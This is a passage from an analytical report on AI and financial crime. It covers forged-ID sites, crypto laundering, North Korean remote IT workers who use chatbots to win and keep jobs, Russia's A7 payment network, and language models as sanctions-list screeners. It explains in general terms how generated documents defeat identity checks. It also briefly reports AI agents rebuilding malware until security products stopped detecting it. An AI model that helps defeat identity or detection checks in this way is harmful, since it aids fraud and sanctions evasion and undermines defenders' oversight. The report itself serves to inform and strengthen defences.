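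Losing the laptop may have deprived investigators of evidence, but they could still buy from the site. In May and June 2024, FBI agents bought five documents there, including a US passport and a Social Security card, and received all of them as advertised. Nazarenko, who sold others the means to defeat KYC checks, had also cashed out his earnings through an exchange account in his own name. The exchange's KYC records therefore identified him, although the FBI may have found him another way.

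Romania extradited Nazarenko in September 2025, and on 26 February 2026 he pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy, which carried a maximum sentence of 15 years. In June the judge called the year he had already spent in jail sufficient punishment, according to Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*. RIA Novosti reports that the prosecution dropped six other counts and that the court ordered his removal to Ukraine. Immigration authorities held him for about two more months and deported him in August.

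That sentence is light compared with the five years that another Ukrainian, Oleksandr Didenko, received for selling stolen identities to North Korean job applicants, according to *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia. The charges may explain part of the difference. Didenko admitted aggravated identity theft, which requires a real victim, and many of the people in OnlyFake's documents may not have existed.

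Similar services remain. Resistant AI claims that several of them have larger template collections and more visitors than OnlyFake ever had, but the company sells software for detecting forged documents, so it has a commercial interest in the size of the problem. Cox reports that the FBI shut down some of OnlyFake's competitors, so their existence is not in doubt.

### AudiA6

AudiA6 was a laundering service for ransomware gangs and other cybercriminals. Its customers sent in stolen crypto and received "cleaned" funds about an hour later, less a commission of 3 to 10 percent. Eurojust's *Cryptocurrency money laundering site shut down thanks to coordinated investigation* (2026), a statement by the EU agency that coordinates prosecutors, puts the total laundered at more than 336 million euros between 2022 and 2025. If all customers paid within that range, the operators earned about 10 to 34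 million euros in commissions.

On 10 June 2026 police in Georgia arrested two alleged administrators, and the authorities seized more than 30 servers and over 80 vehicles. They froze or seized about 778,000 euros in cryptocurrency, roughly 0.2 percent of what the service had allegedly laundered. The IRS, the US tax agency, says a criminal complaint describes the two men as senior members of the organisation and that prosecutors will seek their extradition to Pennsylvania. No court has yet tested these allegations.

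The service relied on accounts at crypto exchanges. Eurojust writes that the group opened thousands of them with "stolen or purchased identities", and that investigators found more than 6,000 KYC records linked to money mules' accounts. Many of the accounts were connected to Russian-speaking intermediaries the group had recruited for the purpose.

Eurojust doesn't allege that the group used AI, and nobody has proved that it did. The recruited intermediaries suggest a more ordinary arrangement, in which people sell the use of their own names. Such a person can hold up a genuine passport and turn their head for the camera. The check then correctly identifies the person opening the account and fails only because someone else will control the money. Some of the identities could still have involved generated images, since the group was active in the same years as OnlyFake and "purchased" could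 cover a forged picture as well as a real person's passport.

AudiA6 is therefore strong evidence that launderers can obtain thousands of false accounts with human labour, but weaker evidence that they will keep relying on it. A mule wants payment, can talk to the police and might run off with the balance, and using a generated identity avoids these problems. Whether generated identities replace mules depends a great deal on how often they pass the checks at account opening.

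### What officials have reported and what anyone has measured

The main official warning in the United States dates from 13 November 2024, when FinCEN (2024) wrote that financial institutions had filed more reports of suspected deepfakes since 2023. Criminals had altered or generated pictures for driving licences and passports and combined them with stolen or invented personal details. Some had opened accounts this way and used them to receive and launder the proceeds of other frauds, such as cheque fraud and online scams.

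The alert is good evidence that banks were seeing a new kind of forgery, but weaker evidence of how common the forgeries were. The identities were "suspected" to be AI-generated, and a bank employee can't always tell whether a fake passport picture was made with an image generator or Photoshop. Reports may also have risen partly because staff had started to look for such forgeries. FinCEN asked institutions to put a standard key term in future reports, which makes such cases easier to count.

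FinCEN also found that institutions often discovered the fakes when they reviewed a customer's account-opening documents again. Sometimes a reverse image search could match the portrait to an online gallery of AI-generated faces. These discoveries were useful to investigators, but the customer had already passed the first check.

FATF describes "hybrid" identities in one unnamed jurisdiction, where criminals collected stolen identity documents and merged the victims' information with that of the suspects. They used these identities to open bank accounts and get past facial recognition. They presumably mixed the two because the victim's name and number match official records and the suspect can appear on camera.

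FATF's two illustrative cases are a $25 million video-call fraud much like the one against Arup and a call centre that ran romance and investment scams, and neither is about getting past customer checks. The authorities apparently explained how deepfakes had helped to do that, but FATF doesn't include the explanation. A third case, from a different part of the survey, comes closer to laundering. Fraudsters advertised a bogus share offering with deepfake news broadcasts, moved the proceeds into crypto wallets, and registered with the wallet provider under synthetic identities. The provider was itself under foreign sanctions, so its identity checks may have been easy to pass.

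Neither FinCEN nor FATF gives a success rate. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) warned that fraudsters can use face-swapping to open accounts and take out loans, but it didn't measure the threat. A bank can't easily count the attempts that worked, because an undetected fake looks like a real customer. Vendors of identity checks mostly count the attacks their products caught, and that count can rise either because there were more attacks or because the products got better at detecting them.

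Laboratory tests avoid this problem, because the testers know which documents are false. In 2024 FinCEN pointed to one such programme, in which the US Department of Homeland Security was testing how well commercial systems detect fake documents, match selfies and check for liveness. Such results allow a fair comparison between products, but they date quickly as image generators improve, and they don't cover everything a criminal might do.

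The best-documented attempt under real conditions is still Cox's single try, which succeeded. One success in one try is statistically compatible with almost any pass rate above 5 percent. The result also dates from early 2024, before the exchange tightened its checks and before the image generators of 2026.

Even a low pass rate might be enough for a criminal, because attempts are cheap. If each generated document costs $15 and a check stops 95 of every 100, a successful account costs $300 in documents on average. If the check stops 99 of 100, it costs $1,500. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but a bank that notices several failures from one phone can refuse further attempts from it, which raises the cost much faster than better detection of forged documents would.

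### Life stories, business records and questions from compliance staff

Image and video generators affect the document, face and liveness checks. Language models have little effect on those checks but could matter when applicants have to explain who they are, where their money comes from or what their company does.

FinCEN lists signs that should make a bank look harder at a customer, including documents that contradict each other and an inability to account satisfactorily for a source of income. Both signs depend on the fraudster making mistakes or running out of answers. One person could keep a single invented customer's story consistent for years, but doing this for a thousand customers, with questions arriving months apart and in several languages, used to require a large staff. A language model would probably save the most labour on this task, and an AI agent with access to each customer's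 mailbox could in principle answer the questions as they came in.

A company needs more paperwork than a person. FATF describes scenarios in which criminals generate invoices to justify transfers, or invent suppliers with websites, product catalogues and correspondence. It says several of its scenarios draw on real cases but doesn't identify which. ACAMS's *When anyone can be anyone*, an opinion piece from a professional body for anti-money-laundering staff, says fraudsters already use fictional people and businesses "maintained by autonomous AI agents operating with minimal human oversight". That would be AI-enabled evasion in Arnold's strict sense, or close to it. Neither OnlyFake nor AudiA6 is known to have worked this way, and FATF's identity cases don't include an example.

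A bank can check a customer's story against records that a language model didn't write, such as the company register. A model can produce ten years of consistent correspondence in an afternoon, but the register will still show that the company was incorporated last month. Criminals can get around this check by buying an older company, but they then still have to deal with people who sell companies.

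### Defences that don't depend on how a document looks

A bank can ask the authority that issued a document whether it is genuine. In the United States, the Social Security Administration can confirm to participating institutions, with the customer's consent, whether a name, birth date and number match its records. Many state licensing agencies offer a similar check for driving licences. These checks detect an invented person however good the picture is, but they don't detect a stolen identity unless the authority also compares the face with the one on file. They are also less practical for exchanges with customers all over the world, which would need a connection to every country whose documents they accept.

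Passport chips let a bank check a document without contacting the issuer each time. Most modern passports contain a chip that stores the holder's details and portrait with a digital signature, a long number that the issuing government calculates from those data with a secret key. The bank's app reads the chip through the customer's phone and verifies the signature with a matching public key. The verification fails if anyone has changed one letter of the name or replaced the portrait, and a forger can't produce a new signature without the secret key. A complete copy of the data would still carry a valid signature, so many passports hold a second secret key that never leaves the chip. The app sends the chip a random number, and only the original chip can return the correct response.

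An image generator can't help with any of this, because the security depends on a key, not appearance. The app can also compare the selfie with the portrait from the chip, which prevents a forger from supplying both pictures. Digital driving licences, which some US states issue to phones, use signatures similarly. The liveness test still matters with all of them, since a thief might have the victim's passport and a deepfake of the victim's face.

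Not everyone has a passport or a recent phone, so institutions tend to accept photographs of documents as well, which are easier for forgers to exploit. Refusing photographs would shut out some honest customers, and FATF wants stronger checks to allow for financial inclusion. One compromise is to accept the photograph but limit what the account can do until the customer provides stronger proof of identity.

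FATF reports that police in the jurisdiction with the hybrid identities recommend liveness tests that rely partly on hardware. FinCEN notes that some systems can detect software that replaces the camera's picture with a recording. FinCEN also treats repeated technical trouble during a live check as a possible warning sign, though many honest customers have bad connections.

Other defences look for links between accounts. A bank may find nothing wrong with one application, but someone who opens hundreds has to reuse phones, internet addresses, email domains or even the table on which the passports are photographed. FATF describes a bank that noticed a company's abnormal payments and asked for photos of its premises. The bank's AI image-analysis software found that the background strongly resembled one in a counterfeit document from an earlier high-risk customer. FATF doesn't establish whether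 the photos were AI-generated. Better image generators could give each fake premises a different background, so this clue may not last, but they wouldn't hide shared phones or payments from all the accounts to the same few recipients.

Links between accounts can also expose mules who pass every identity test with their own faces. AudiA6's operators registered many of their mule accounts with email addresses on domains they controlled. Eurojust published 19 of those domains so that exchanges could search their customer records for them. Each exchange had been able to see only its own share of the accounts, so an unfamiliar email domain on one customer's form was unlikely to attract attention until investigators combined the records.

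## North Korean remote workers and their use of AI

Oleksandr Didenko sold stolen identities to North Korean programmers who were applying for remote work at American companies. Most of what such workers earn goes to the North Korean government, which is under sanctions. Unlike the hackers who robbed Binance in October 2026, they usually do the work that the victim pays for. AI companies have found workers like them among their own users, so there is better direct evidence of language model use here than in the Binance theft or AudiA6. That evidence is mostly about how the workers get and do their jobs, with little about what happens to their wages.

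### Why a salary can break sanctions

An American company that knowingly hires a programmer in Pyongyang breaks the law. US sanctions block the property of the North Korean government, and Executive Order 13810 of 2017 allows the Treasury to sanction any North Korean whose commercial activity earns revenue for that government or the ruling Workers' Party. The Treasury can do this even if no one has stolen or lied. In March 2026 it used this power against a North Korean called Yun, who sold IT services as a freelancer, and sanctioned two foreigners for helping with the payments and contracts.

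According to the Treasury statement reported in The Korea Times' *US sanctions N. Korean network accused of defrauding businesses* (2026), North Korea takes most of these workers' wages and spends the money on weapons programmes. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) can impose civil penalties even on employers who violate sanctions unknowingly. In the Arizona case, though, prosecutors treated the employers as victims of fraud.

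In December 2017 the UN Security Council gave member states two years to send home North Koreans earning money on their territory, with few exceptions. A UN panel of experts monitored the sanctions until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2024. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, then set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, which produced the count of $2.8 billion in crypto stolen up to September 2025. The team's October 2025 report found North Korean IT workers in at least eight countries, with the largest number in China. All the team's members support the sanctions, so it is less neutral than the UN panel was.

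Estimates of the workers' total earnings vary because nobody outside North Korea has access to the payroll records. The U.S. Treasury estimated nearly $800 million for 2024, while Fortune (2025) reported up to $600 million a year. Even the higher estimate is about an eighth of the $6.3 billion that hackers took from Binance in October 2026.

### The Arizona case

Christina Chapman ran part of such a scheme from a house in Litchfield Park, Arizona. It brought in more than $17 million from 309 US companies and two foreign ones, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). Prosecutors announced the first charges in May 2024, along with the charges against Didenko (IRS, *Charges and seizures brought in fraud scheme aimed at denying revenue*, 2024).

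The workers collected job advertisements from companies they wanted to join and applied under the names of real Americans. The scheme used 68 stolen identities, each at an average of between four and five companies. Because the identities belong to real people, a background check may find nothing wrong. The employers included a car maker, an aerospace manufacturer and one of the five largest television networks. The workers also tried to get jobs at two US government agencies, mostly without success.

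Companies usually send laptops to the remote workers they hire. In this case the laptops went to Chapman, who kept them running at home with notes showing which company and identity each belonged to. Investigators call this a laptop farm. The worker controls the laptop from abroad, while the employer sees an American address and internet connection. Chapman also shipped 49 laptops and other devices overseas, several of them to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. When agents searched the house in October 2023, they seized more than 90 laptops.

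Chapman also received the workers' wages. Some employers paid by direct deposit into her bank accounts, and others sent payroll cheques, which she forged in the names of the people whose identities the workers had stolen. She then transferred money to individuals overseas. Much of the income appeared in US tax and Social Security records as the earnings of the identity theft victims.

Chapman charged the North Koreans $176,850 for her help, Fortune reports, or about 1 percent of the revenue. A judge ordered her to pay that amount. She also forfeited about $284,600 that was due to go to the North Koreans, and was sentenced to eight and a half years in prison.

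She pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and conspiracy to launder money, none of which is a sanctions offence. Prosecutors may have found it easier to prove lies to employers than to prove where each dollar ended up, and they describe the money going only as far as the unnamed individuals overseas. The State Department made the link to the weapons programme. According to CyberScoop, it tied the workers to North Korea's Munitions Industry Department when it offered up to $5 million for information about three of them and their manager.

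The prosecutors don't mention AI in their account. They described the scheme as lasting years, and the search took place less than a year after ChatGPT was released, so the scheme must have worked without such tools for much of that time.

### The route from the worker to the state

Later sanctions reveal part of the route that the Arizona case leaves out. On 28 October 2026, the U.S. Treasury sanctioned one organisation and ten people, eight of them North Korean and two Russian. It announced the sanctions in *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*.

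Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions 10 People and One Entity* (2026), a summary of the release, says that Vitold Obertas, a Russian, had converted nearly $2 million in cryptocurrency and at least $1.25 million in other currencies for North Korean officials since January 2025. It says that Ilya Boykov, also Russian, had exchanged the equivalent of $3.5 million for a company called Alis since 2024. The Insider's *U.S. sanctions two Russian nationals for helping North Korea exchange cryptocurrency* (2026) adds that Boykov also tracked transactions and provided logistical support. Greig's *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (2026) attributes at least $3.5 million in cryptocurrency to Obertas as well, but this conflicts with the other two accounts and may be a mix-up with Boykov.

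The North Koreans include managers as well as workers. Kim Ki Hyok leads a delegation of IT workers in Russia, checks that they meet their earnings targets, and has transferred nearly $500,000 in cryptocurrency for the delegation since 2024. Six younger men worked for the First Financial and Technical Development Center, a North Korean organisation in Vladivostok, and together earned over $750,000 for it from 2025 onwards, an average of about $125,000 each in less than two years.

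Intermediaries in other countries have done similar work. The Record's *US sanctions North Korea IT worker networks in Laos, Vietnam* reports that a Vietnamese firm converted about $2.5 million between 2023 and 2025 for Amnokgang, a North Korean company that manages IT workers. Obertas also acted for Amnokgang. In an earlier release, the U.S. Treasury described workers using Chinese nationals as banking proxies so that the payments seemed to come from someone else.

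These are the Treasury's findings, and no court had to test them before the sanctions took effect. They concern several networks, and no published case traces one salary from an American payroll to Pyongyang. Still, the findings are consistent enough with each other to make the overall route believable.

### What AI companies found in their accounts

In January 2025 Google published *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, a survey of how state-backed hackers had used its model Gemini. One North Korean group had used it to draft cover letters, research average salaries and ask about jobs on LinkedIn. Such users are hard to spot from their questions alone because, as Google acknowledged, many of these topics would be common for anyone looking for a job.

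OpenAI reported in February 2025 that it had banned accounts whose users wrote résumés and cover letters for invented applicants. Once these users seemed to have a job, they used ChatGPT to write code and messages to colleagues, and to think of excuses for avoiding video calls or logging in from unexpected countries. In June, OpenAI described other users who had tried to automate writing résumés tailored to particular job advertisements. It said it could not determine these users' location or nationality, but that their behaviour matched what others had reported about North Korean workers.

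The *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) from Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, has the most detailed breakdown of the workers' AI use. Front-end development (the parts of a website or app that users see) made up 61 percent of the activity, and other programming and scripting 26 percent. Interviews were part of the remainder. In a shorter summary, Anthropic (2025) says the workers used Claude to win and keep remote jobs at Fortune 500 technology companies. Much of the use was therefore probably for the job itself, though some of the programming may have been practice or tests set by employers.

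Anthropic found the accounts through public reporting on the scheme and found more by privately exchanging intelligence with partners. Relying on outside leads makes sense because a request to fix a page layout looks the same whether it comes from an honest programmer or a North Korean worker in the scheme. But the percentages therefore describe the accounts those leads pointed to, and workers nobody had noticed may use AI differently.

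Anthropic claims that the workers "appear unable to perform basic technical tasks or professional communication without AI assistance". If so, AI has allowed North Korea to place people who could not have held these jobs before. The scheme would then depend less on the state's ability to train good programmers, which takes years. However, a log of requests doesn't show whether a worker could have done the tasks alone. A competent worker might hand over even easy tasks to save time, especially when holding several jobs under several names. The claim is more convincing for English emails than for code, since plenty of capable programmers now use models to write most of their code.

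An AI company usually can't tell whether an applicant got the job unless the user mentions it or pastes in material from work. It doesn't see the payroll, the bank account or the crypto wallet, or what the same person does with another company's model. Models that anyone can download and run leave no account records. The published cases also aren't a representative sample. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes its cases as the most notable and novel ones rather than typical misuse.

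Company records can still reveal a good deal when criminals use AI agents. The 2026 report describes a Russian espionage group whose agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, then rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. If an AI agent running on a commercial model were moving the workers' wages, similar records might show it.

### AI for the job and AI for the wages

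There is good evidence that North Korean workers use AI to win and keep jobs. It comes from three AI companies with access to different records, and outside security researchers agree. Microsoft, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), also says AI helps the workers get hired and stay hired. This is AI-assisted evasion in Arnold's sense, because people choose the jobs, attend the meetings and hand over the pay.

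The only evidence that AI helped to move the wages is one ambiguous sentence. According to Newsroom America, OFAC said that the networks had used elaborate crypto payments, laundering methods and new technology, including AI tools, "to generate and transfer millions of dollars" for the North Korean government. The sentence doesn't specify which tools served which purpose, so it could mean that AI helped with the transfers. Greig reports the Treasury as saying that the Vladivostok organisation helped workers use AI when applying for jobs, and describes its laundering methods separately. On that reading, AI helped to generate the money, and cryptocurrency and human intermediaries helped to transfer it.

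None of these accounts shows a language model moving wages. It may still happen, since AI companies can't see wallets and the Treasury doesn't publish its evidence. But given the amounts involved, an AI agent probably wouldn't save much labour. Boykov's $3.5 million works out at roughly $100,000 a month, which one person can exchange by hand. Yun's payments came to just over $70,000 across several dozen transactions, so a typical one was a few thousand dollars at most. Getting hired at hundreds of companies, by contrast, takes thousands of letters, forms and interviews, mostly in a foreign language. An agent might save more labour on the payments if banks started asking many more questions about them.

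### What exposes the workers

Language models can improve the workers' English, but the workers still need somewhere to receive their employers' laptops. The companies whose laptops Chapman hosted each sent one to what looked like an ordinary house. Only someone who could compare deliveries from many companies would have seen that dozens of new employees supposedly lived there. In October 2026 the Justice Department disrupted dozens of laptop farms in Texas and arrested two people, so the workers evidently still needed such places several years after language models became widely available.

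A worker's internet connection can also expose them. The Hacker News describes one who lost the job after ten days because of logins from China. A laptop farm is meant to prevent this, but it creates other signs, such as remote-control software on the computer or several supposedly unrelated employees sharing one home internet connection. An employer will notice the shared connection only if it has hired more than one of them.

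Payments link the false identities to one another. Wages in many different names went into Chapman's accounts, so a bank that compared those names with the account holder's had a good chance of noticing the mismatch. Tax records offer another check, because they may show one person earning several full-time salaries in different parts of the country. The identity's real owner may also receive a tax bill for work they never did.

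Cryptocurrency hides names but can still reveal links between networks. OFAC's *North Korea Designations; Democratic Republic of the Congo-related Designations* (2026) lists the same Ethereum address for Obertas and Boykov, whom the Treasury describes as serving different North Korean companies. One of them may have used the other's wallet, or both may have paid the same broker. OFAC doesn't explain the link, but the shared address gives investigators a reason to examine the two men's transactions together.

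The same entries suggest that the state sends workers abroad in groups. North Korea issued passports to four of the six Vladivostok workers on the same day in September 2025, and the passport numbers fall within a range of seven consecutive numbers. American employers never see these passports, since the workers apply under other names, but banks and officials in Russia might.

The scheme still needs people in the United States, and they are a weak point because they can be careless, get caught or talk to the police. American courts have convicted several, including an active-duty soldier. Greig reports an FBI warning that North Koreans now offer Americans who are short of money freelance work, such as keeping a laptop at home or attending an interview for someone else. If they still pay people to attend interviews, AI-written answers and deepfake video probably don't work reliably enough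 to replace a person. An employer can make the scheme harder by having new staff collect their laptops in person and show identification. The workers could send someone else, but that person would have to match the stolen identity, and the employer would have met a suspect whom the police could look for.

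## Russia's A7 payment network and the matching of names to sanctions lists

The North Korean workers passed background checks because they applied under the names of real Americans, whom no government had sanctioned. Russian importers can get past sanctions screening in a similar way through A7, a payment network that places an unsanctioned foreign company between the importer and the bank. In tests, language models match names to sanctions lists better than older software does, but matching names can't identify a customer whose name isn't in the payment.

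### How software compares names

Screening software measures how similar two names are and raises an alert when the score reaches a threshold the bank has chosen. Looking only for exact matches would miss too many matches, because passport offices and banks convert Arabic, Russian, Chinese and Persian names to the Latin alphabet in different ways, and people make typing errors.

One common measure, edit distance, is the smallest number of letters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one name into the other. "Mohammed" becomes "Muhamad" in three changes: the o becomes a u, one m is deleted, and the e becomes an a. Dividing 3 by the length of the longer name, eight letters, and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity of 1 − 3/8 = 0.625. Identical names score 1.

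Whether the software flags a pair then depends on the threshold:

| Names compared | Changes | Similarity | Alert at 0.6 | Alert at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammed, Mohamed | 1 | 0.875 | yes | yes |
| Mohammed, Muhamad | 3 | 0.625 | yes | no |
| Robert, Rupert | 2 | 0.667 | yes | no |
| Marina, Martina | 1 | 0.857 | yes | yes |

Screening software with a similarity threshold of 0.8 can miss a listed Mohammed whose name is spelled Muhamad. A threshold of 0.6 catches that spelling but also flags Rupert when the list contains a Robert. No threshold gets both pairs right, because Robert and Rupert score as more similar than the two spellings of Mohammed. At 0.65, for example, the software would flag Rupert but miss Muhamad.

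Banks tend to choose low thresholds because the authorities can fine a bank for a missed match even if the bank didn't know about it, while a false alarm only takes up staff time and delays a payment. With low thresholds, commonly more than nine in ten alerts are false, because listed people are so rare. Suppose that 10 of a bank's million daily payments involve a listed person and the software wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. Staff must then read about 1,000 false alerts to find at most 10 true ones.

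Other measures correct some weaknesses of edit distance. One gives more weight to the beginning of a name, and another sorts the words alphabetically, so that "Horizon Trading" matches "Trading Horizon". According to *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (2025), a study by Federal Reserve staff members Allen and Hatfield, the search tool on OFAC's website combines two such measures with an algorithm that compares how names sound.

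Sanctions lists also include known aliases, which can link names that look nothing alike, such as a company's current and former names. Each alias is another entry that an innocent customer's name might resemble, so longer alias lists also raise more false alarms. Addresses and dates of birth help staff dismiss those false alarms.

US sanctions also cover companies that aren't on the sanctions list if sanctioned persons own half or more of them. MyChesCo's *Treasury Rolls Out New Sanctions, Cyber Designations, and Bank Crackdown* mentions this "50 percent rule" among the risks for businesses. OFAC adds the stakes together, so a company is covered if one sanctioned person owns 30 percent and another owns 25 percent. The rule also applies down a chain of companies. To apply it, a bank has to know who owns a company before it can compare the owners' names with the list.

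### How A7 keeps its customers out of the payment

Ilan Shor, a fugitive Moldovan oligarch with a fraud conviction, and Promsvyazbank, a Russian state-owned bank, created A7 in late 2024, according to The Insider's *U.S. Treasury designates fugitive oligarch Ilan Shor’s Russia-linked A7 payment network* (2026). The United States had already sanctioned both. Dallas Express describes them as the owners of A7 and its subsidiaries, so the 50 percent rule presumably covered A7 from the start. The United States added A7 itself to its sanctions list in August 2025. On 1 October 2026, OFAC also designated the network a significant transnational criminal organisation.

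A7 works through hundreds of companies outside Russia. The Treasury calls them "Sub-Agents", but they are legal entities, many of them shell companies, not AI agents. When a client in Russia needs to pay someone abroad, one of these companies makes the payment, and falsified trade documents present it as an ordinary commercial transaction. MLex's *A7 Network uses ‘constellation’ of sub-agents to access financial system, US says* reports the Treasury's finding that the firm reaches the global financial system without a sanctioned customer "appearing in the payment chain".

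The Treasury says that the network's clients included Iran's central bank, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Hamas and cybercriminals, as well as Russians. The Insider reports that one intermediary company worked with participants in Iran's "shadow fleet" of oil tankers and received nearly $140 million, and that another sent about $1.6 million to a company linked to weapons procurement for Iran. Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions A7 Network, a Russian-Tied Shadow Banking Web Used by Iran* (2026), a summary of the Treasury's announcement, adds that A7 facilitated transactions related to North Korean thefts from crypto exchanges. As with the sanctions over IT workers, the Treasury did not need a court to test these findings before it imposed sanctions.

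A7's size is harder to establish. In January 2026 the network claimed to process more than 2,000 transactions a day and put its total volume at more than 7.5 trillion roubles. The Treasury converts this to $91.5 billion, about 13 percent of Russia's foreign trade in 2025. FinCEN, however, found only a little over $17 billion passing through the intermediary companies between January 2025 and June 2026, less than a fifth of A7's figure. Perhaps FinCEN identified only some of the companies, or A7 exaggerated to attract customers, or much of the volume moved in other ways, such as through A7's crypto token.

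Meduza's *U.S. designates Russia-linked sanctions-evasion payment network A7* (2026) cites Promsvyazbank's estimate of 7.5 billion roubles for the first half of 2025. That is only about $90 million, which is hard to reconcile with either of the other figures. "Billion" may be a mistake for "trillion".

### The A7A5 token and the Chainalysis figures

A7A5 is a stablecoin tied to the rouble. The Kyrgyz company Old Vector issues it and developed it with Garantex, a crypto exchange under sanctions. After the authorities disrupted Garantex, the exchange moved its customers and funds to a new exchange, Grinex, and used A7A5 to compensate users for their losses, according to Dallas Express.

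"Garantex" and "Grinex" are three changes apart, with a similarity of 0.625, the same as Mohammed and Muhamad. A screening system with a low enough threshold would have flagged the new exchange, but only by luck, because its founders could have chosen any name.

Freezing a stablecoin requires the issuer's cooperation. Old Vector has been under US sanctions since August 2025 and issues a token that serves a sanctioned network, so it has little reason to freeze its customers' money when the US government asks.

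Chainalysis' *Crypto Sanctions* (2026) reports that A7A5 processed $93.3 billion in less than a year. It also reports that the value received by sanctioned entities rose by 694 percent in 2025, which drove the total for all illicit crypto transactions to a record $154 billion. If that total includes all of A7A5's volume, the token accounts for about 60 percent of it.

The increase is therefore weak evidence of how sanctions evaders in general behaved in 2025. A7A5 and the exchanges that developed around it were new, so all their volume counts as growth. The total for sanctioned entities also depends on whom governments sanction. Adding one large exchange to a list can raise the total sharply even if nobody sends more money.

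Transaction volume can also overstate how much money reached its destination, because a trader who buys and sells the same tokens ten times adds to the volume each time. Chainalysis's statistic is the value that sanctioned entities received, which can include payments unrelated to evading sanctions, although the report's headline describes the rise as one in "state-driven sanctions evasion". Chainalysis also has to infer which wallets belong to those entities. These limits don't make the growth imaginary, since even a fraction of $93.3 billion would be a lot of trade. But the figure can't be added to A7's claimed $91.5 billion, because the two may include some of the same payments.

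### Whether AI could build a network like A7

None of these accounts of A7 mentions AI. On the public record, the network grew to this size with paperwork, bank accounts and people. This doesn't prove that nobody used AI, since a falsified invoice doesn't show how it was written, and someone in an organisation with hundreds of companies has probably used a chatbot to help write a letter. But the Treasury did mention AI tools four weeks later, when it sanctioned the people who supported North Korean IT workers.

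Arnold argues that paperwork limits today's evasion networks and that generative AI could automate most of it. Software could invent registration details that appear unrelated, maintain a basic website for each company, and make small transactions to make it look like a real business. It could also design chains of ownership across several countries, with trusts, nominee shareholders and invented directors. Investigators currently look for clerical errors and for addresses, directors or service providers that several companies share. Without these clues, Arnold argues, much of the current method for identifying owners would stop working.

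The argument about clerical errors is convincing. Language models can cheaply keep names, dates and addresses consistent across thousands of forms, and ordinary software can check the result. New clues might replace the old ones, for instance if one model writes business descriptions for five hundred companies and they all sound alike, but a careful operator could correct for that.

Arnold also suggests that a network of shell companies could lie dormant until an evader needs it, for example when a government announces new sanctions. Maintaining hundreds of such companies for years used to require paying someone to file their accounts. Dormant networks would make the founding date in a company register less useful to banks, because a shell company that has filed tidy accounts for four years stands out less than a new one.

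Shared addresses and service providers are harder for software to remove. A company needs an address that can receive letters from the register and the bank, and someone has to pay for it. Evaders use the same few formation firms because those firms ask few questions, and better-written forms don't create more such firms. The claim that AI could produce ownership structures "mathematically optimised for obfuscation" is weaker still. Arnold doesn't name any network built this way. To optimise a structure, the software would need to know which structures get caught, but banks often close accounts without explaining why.

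A7 is a useful test of how much clerical work matters. Even if all of its 2,000 daily transactions went through just 200 intermediary companies, each company would handle about ten a day, and one or two office workers could prepare the documents. If the claimed total were spread over a year of transactions at that daily volume, the average payment would be about $125,000, so the wages of the people preparing the documents would be a minor cost.

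Discovering the A7 network wouldn't have required clerical errors, either. A7 published its own transaction figures. In April 2026, according to The Insider, the *Financial Times* identified Mikhail Dorofeyev, Promsvyazbank's deputy chairman, at the opening of A7's office in Nigeria, and the EU sanctioned him in July. A7 did need to hide which foreign companies worked for it.

A7 needs several things that software doesn't provide. One is the trust of its clients, who hand over money in Russia and rely on a company they may never have heard of to pay their supplier abroad. They trust a network led by a man convicted of fraud, probably in large part because a state-owned bank is involved. The intermediary companies also need accounts at banks that can send money internationally, with enough foreign currency in them to make the payments. People in other countries have to be willing to put their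 names on the companies and answer the bank's questions, at the risk of sanctions or prosecution.

AI would probably help a smaller evader more than it would help A7, because a state-backed network can already afford clerks to do the paperwork. But a smaller evader who automated the paperwork would still lack A7's bank access and partners.

The argument has more force if the authorities start naming intermediary companies quickly. A7 would then have to replace them just as quickly, and software that keeps spare companies ready would be valuable. So far A7 has had plenty of time, since about 22 months passed between its creation and FinCEN's proposal to prohibit transfers involving its intermediary companies.

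### Language models as screeners

Screening staff spend most of their time on false alarms, the problem on which language models have done best. Allen and Hatfield took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists. They paired each with an identical copy, an unrelated entry, a variant with the same meaning, and a near miss with a different meaning, which made 2,756 pairs. OpenAI's GPT-4o helped to write the variants and near misses, and the researchers reviewed them in small batches. Eight other models, a larger and a smaller one from each of four developers, then scored every pair from 0 to 100.

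Two of the study's examples show why counting character changes isn't enough. "NVC International" is one change away from "NPC International", so their similarity is 0.94, although they count as different companies in the study. "N.P.C. Int'l" is the same company as "NPC International", but turning one into the other takes twelve changes, so their similarity is only 0.29. A program can avoid the second mistake by removing full stops and writing out common abbreviations. Allen and Hatfield did this before their main comparison, which makes it fairer to the older methods.

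Averaged over several realistic thresholds, the larger language models produced 92 percent fewer false positives than the best of those methods and found 11 percent more of the true matches. The smaller models produced 80 percent fewer false positives and found as many true matches as the larger ones. If the 92 percent reduction held at the imaginary bank with 1,000 false alerts a day, its staff would have 80 left to read. The language models were also less sensitive to the choice of threshold, because they scored most pairs close to 0 or 100.

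The full gain probably wouldn't carry over to a real bank. Half the pairs in the test were true matches, whereas in practice almost none are. The researchers compared pairs of names rather than searching the whole list for each one. They chose ten countries whose languages they could check. All ten use the Latin alphabet, but the most common original languages on OFAC's lists are Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Persian. The researchers also left out people's names because those raise problems of pronunciation that the study didn't cover, so it doesn't establish how well a language model would match Mohammed with Muhamad.

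A more awkward problem is that the study counts a match between NVC International and NPC International as a false positive, treating NVC as an innocent company with a similar name. NVC could also be a front that NPC's owners named carelessly, or a typing error in a payment to NPC itself, so a compliance officer might want to see the alert. A model that confidently scores such pairs near 0 saves work if the resemblance is a coincidence, but otherwise it makes a serious mistake that lowering the threshold won't fix.

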